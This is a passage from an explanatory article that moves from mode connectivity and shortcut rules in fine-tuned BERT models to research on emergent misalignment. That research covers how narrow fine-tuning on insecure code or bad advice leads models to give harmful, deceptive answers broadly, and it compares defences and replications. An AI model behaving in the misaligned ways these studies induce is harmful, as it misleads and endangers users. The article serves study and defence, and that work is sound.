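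To sort all the models, Juneja and colleagues needed a stricter measure, the convexity gap, which is the highest barrier between any two points on a line. Suppose the loss is 0.5 at both ends and passes through 0.3, 0.45 and 0.3 in between. It never exceeds 0.5, so the barrier between the ends is zero. But the barrier between the two points at 0.3 is 0.15, so the convexity gap is 0.15.

The models fell into two clusters. Cluster membership predicted accuracy on the word-overlap test much better than sharpness, which was also a poor predictor in Andriushchenko and colleagues' comparisons. The larger cluster did better on this test but often failed another. Its models tended to treat a sentence as implying every complete clause inside it, so that "if the artist slept, the actor ran" would imply that the artist slept. These models had learned to use grammatical structure without learning the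 intended rule.

Models trained on a second task, deciding whether two questions mean the same thing, also formed two clusters. Juneja and colleagues followed these models during training. Those near the border between the clusters sometimes drifted into the one that generalised better, while those near the centre of either cluster moved further into it. Longer training would therefore not have corrected most of the models that relied on the shortcut.

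The clusters match the rules only approximately. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) calls the two ways of dividing the models essentially equivalent, but Juneja and colleagues describe a gradual relationship, in which models near the border between clusters behave a little like those on the other side. The clusters also differ slightly in accuracy on ordinary MNLI examples. A curved path of low loss usually exists between trained networks, even when there is a barrier on the straight line between them.

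### What a barrier says about the rule

Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2022), in *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, generalise the link between barriers and rules. They count two models as using similar mechanisms if the same changes to the input leave both models' predictions unchanged. For example, replacing an image's background doesn't change the prediction of a classifier that ignores backgrounds. They argue that if two models lack linear connectivity, their mechanisms differ.

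This can hold only after allowing for the order of the hidden units, because the absolute-value network's two perfect settings differ only in that order, yet the barrier between them is 1. Unit order probably doesn't explain the BERT clusters. All the models started from the same pretrained units, and when Juneja and colleagues looked for a matching of units between runs that beat the original order, they found none.

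The converse fails even in simple cases. For the two-weight classifier with squared error, the intended rule and the shortcut lie on the same line of weights that fit the training data perfectly, so the barrier between them is zero. A low barrier on the training distribution is therefore not evidence that two models use the same rule.

Lubana and colleagues also show that ordinary fine-tuning can leave a model's reliance on a shortcut in place. The new data can give the model almost no gradient away from the shortcut, which is also why the copy that began with the shortcut kept it in the table at the start of this section. They propose a connectivity-based fine-tuning method that targets this reliance directly, and test it on artificial datasets.

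For larger language models, barriers matter mostly to engineers who merge fine-tuned models by averaging their weights. The survey *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models fine-tuned from one pretrained model are much better connected than models trained independently. *Are we Merging the Right Models?* (2026) found that the barriers grew with longer fine-tuning but stayed below 0.35, even at five times the reference length of training.

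That paper suggests that the fine-tuning method, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), keeps the models inside the pretrained basin. LoRA freezes each original weight matrix W and learns an addition B·A, where B and A are narrow matrices. For a 5,000 × 5,000 matrix, a rank-32 addition has 320,000 trainable numbers, compared with 25 million in the full matrix.

### Bad advice on one subject, misbehaviour on many

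In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to write code with hidden security flaws. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment, where "misaligned" answers are harmful, deceptive or otherwise contrary to what the developers want. Turner, Soligo and colleagues report in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* that experts surveyed before the result was published had not expected it.

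Turner and colleagues created further training sets from bad medical advice, risky financial advice and advice on extreme sports. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) used 168 questions from outside the training subject to test models fine-tuned on these sets. The share of misaligned answers was 26.8% after medical training, 34.5% after financial training and 27.3% after sports training.

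The rules "give bad medical advice" and "give bad advice about everything" fit a training set of medical questions equally well, so the data do not determine how far the bad behaviour should spread. Soligo, Turner and colleagues compared these narrow and general solutions in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (2026).

Ordinary fine-tuning led to the general solution. To suppress it, Soligo and colleagues added a penalty on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the fine-tuned model and the original. For two sets of probabilities p and q over the possible next words, this is

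Σ p · log(p/q).

The divergence is zero if the two models make the same predictions. If the original model gives a good answer a probability of 0.9 and a bad one 0.1, and fine-tuning reverses these, the divergence is about 1.76.

Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025) summarise the comparison in a version of *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* revised for a 2026 conference. The general solution needs a smaller change to the weights, measured by its norm, and is more stable. If the narrow solution is trained a little further without the penalty, the misbehaviour spreads again.

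### Why the general solution can be the shorter one

The two-weight classifier can illustrate the difference in norm. Let w1 and w2 now be changes to a pretrained model's weights, both starting at zero. Suppose x1 is a feature found only in medical questions, and x2 is a feature that all requests for advice share. A medical question has features (1, 2), and a request for advice on another subject has (0, 2). The score measures how strongly the model favours a bad answer, and training on medical questions minimises (w1 + 2·w2 − 1)².

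| Change to the weights | Length | Loss | Loss when scaled to length 0.5 | Score on other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), narrow | 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| (0, 0.5), general | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

For changes of equal length, the general one fits the medical data better. Gradient descent starting from zero reaches (0.2, 0.4), which gives a score of 0.8 on other subjects. Gradient descent usually tends to find solutions with small weights, but here it tends to find solutions close to the pretrained weights. The general solution is favored in this case because the shared feature has the larger value, and pretraining determines which features a model has and how strong they are.

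The example does not reproduce the difference in stability. Its loss depends only on w1 + 2·w2, so a given change to the weights raises the loss equally at both solutions.

Soligo and colleagues' comparison shows that both solutions exist and that ordinary training reaches the shorter, more stable one. It does not establish that training reaches this solution because it is shorter or more stable. Both properties are measured on the weights, and the work on flat minima showed that such measurements can change while the function stays the same. A direct test would make the narrow solution the shorter one, without changing the training answers, and check whether fine-tuning then reached it.

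### Getting the narrow solution from data

Kaczér and colleagues looked for training methods that prevent broad misbehaviour but still let a model learn the narrow task. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with about seven billion weights, on four sets of bad answers. The table gives the percentage of misaligned answers to general questions ("broad") and to new questions on the training subject ("narrow"). Each figure comes from one run.

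| Training subject | Broad, no safeguard | Narrow, no safeguard | Broad, KL penalty | Narrow, KL penalty | Broad, added data | Narrow, added data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 4.0 | 51.6 | 0.4 | 25.7 | 0.3 | 52.8 |
| Legal | 25.3 | 22.7 | 2.2 | 8.7 | 0.8 | 21.7 |
| Medical | 19.8 | 51.7 | 1.6 | 35.8 | 1.5 | 52.4 |
| Security | 26.3 | 16.8 | 2.0 | 6.6 | 1.3 | 18.2 |

The narrow rates for legal and security questions are low partly because many answers on these subjects were incoherent, and the judge counted an answer as misaligned only if it was coherent.

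The KL penalty reduced broad misbehaviour, but it also made the model learn the narrow task much less well. Kaczér and colleagues calculated the penalty on the training questions, so it discouraged the answers the model was being trained to give. A penalty calculated only on other subjects would not discourage those answers directly.

Kaczér and colleagues got better results by mixing in 5% ordinary questions with good answers. They chose answers that were much less likely under models already known to be misaligned than under an aligned model. They left out refusals because these had made the models less coherent. Broad misbehaviour fell by over 90% in every reported case, and performance on the narrow task barely declined.

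In the small example, such data correspond to a request on another subject, (0, 2), with a target score of 0. This forces w2 to zero and leaves only the narrow solution, (1, 0). A few examples on which the rules disagree removed most of the ambiguity, as with the shortcut counterexamples in the previous section. The narrow solution may not be hard to specify, even though it is hard to reach by penalising the model's answers during training.

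### Changing the training schedule or the starting features

Ordinary training might also reach different minima if the step size varied. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on risky financial advice with several schedules, some of which repeatedly raised and lowered the step size. They looked for pairs of runs in which one had a lower training loss and better behaviour on other subjects than the other.

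With only 24 test questions, such pairs differed by up to 19 points on a 100-point scale. With 200 or more, the largest difference was between 1.5 and 4.1 points, so most of the apparent advantage was noise. Runs with lower training loss generally behaved worse. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues conclude that the schedules led either to the same minimum or to different minima with the same problem.

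Changing what the model can represent had a far larger effect. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) identified a small set of directions in the model's internal activations that existed before fine-tuning. Removing these directions throughout fine-tuning cut broad misbehaviour from 27.7% of answers to zero, while removing the same number of random directions left it at 27.5%. Removing the identified directions from the gradients instead of the activations made no difference.

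This supports the idea that fine-tuning uses features that pretraining and earlier fine-tuning had already produced. Another possibility, noted in the paper, is that the removal may have made the model better behaved in general without blocking a particular route.

### How general is the general solution?

Soligo and colleagues found that models fine-tuned on different kinds of bad advice develop nearly the same internal direction for misalignment. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, dispute that this is true of all training data. They compared directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. In the model Olmo, the average similarity was 0.77 between the directions from medical and financial training, but −0.04 between those from medical and insecure-code training.

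Removing the wrong direction could make misalignment worse. The Olmo model trained on bad medical advice gave misaligned answers 4.5% of the time. Removing its own direction reduced this to 1.3%, but removing the insecure-code model's direction raised it to 15.3%.

Li and colleagues instead predict misbehaviour from the distance between a new question and the training questions, measured inside the model before fine-tuning. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the average rank correlation between distance and harmfulness was −0.73, so questions closer to the training data tended to get more harmful answers. This figure uses averages over groups of up to 20 questions, at the layer where the relationship was strongest, so predictions for single questions would be less accurate.

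The format of the data also mattered. Li and colleagues rewrote advice as code, and code as advice, while keeping the content, and both changes weakened the effect, by 52.5% on average. For advice rewritten as code, this fits the distance account, since code has less in common with ordinary questions. It is less clear why insecure code also has less effect when rewritten as advice.

A model can therefore learn a rule that covers more than medical questions but not every question. How far the rule extends depends on what the new questions share with the training questions in the pretrained model's representation.

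### Replications on more models

Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) ran the largest test by model size in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*. They reproduced the original result with GPT-4o, then fine-tuned 12 open models, the largest with 671 billion weights, on insecure code. As a control, they also trained each model on secure code, because fine-tuning on harmless data can also damage a model's behaviour. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues saw such damage even after training on the most highly rated answers from a chemistry forum.

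Only two of the 12 models, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, became significantly more misaligned than their controls with both random seeds. Three more did so with only one seed. One of these, Llama-3.1-70B, had increases of 1.0 and 2.1 points on a 10-point scale. Only the larger increase was significant, so counting significant results may exaggerate the difference between seeds.

Schreiber and Goldstein also tested the models at intervals during training. In the seven runs with broad misbehaviour, the models had learned an average of 93% of the coding task at the last checkpoint before the misbehaviour became detectable. Stopping there gives a nearly narrow model without any penalty. This result is compatible with the general solution being easier to reach, because the training loss can keep falling after the model has mostly learned the task, and lower loss went with broader misbehaviour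 in Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues' runs. But a checkpoint counted as safe if its difference from the control was not statistically significant, so a small effect could have been missed. With medical data, the bad behaviour was harder to separate from the task.

Other replications found the effect but raised doubts about how robust it is. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) made models misaligned and found that a few good examples seemed to reverse this almost at once, but most of the apparent recovery came from a difference in answer length. When the lengths matched, the models could go through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) compares LoRA with training all the weights and describes the effect in Qwen2.5 as dependent on the method.

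How model size affects misalignment is also unsettled. Schreiber and Goldstein found a correlation of 0.67 between a model's size and its increase in misalignment, with consistent effects only above 200 billion weights. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) tested eight open models on 13 datasets and found large differences between models but no clear relationship with size. It used only one seed for each of the 104 combinations of model and dataset, so some of those differences could come from variation between runs, like that among the 100 copies of BERT.
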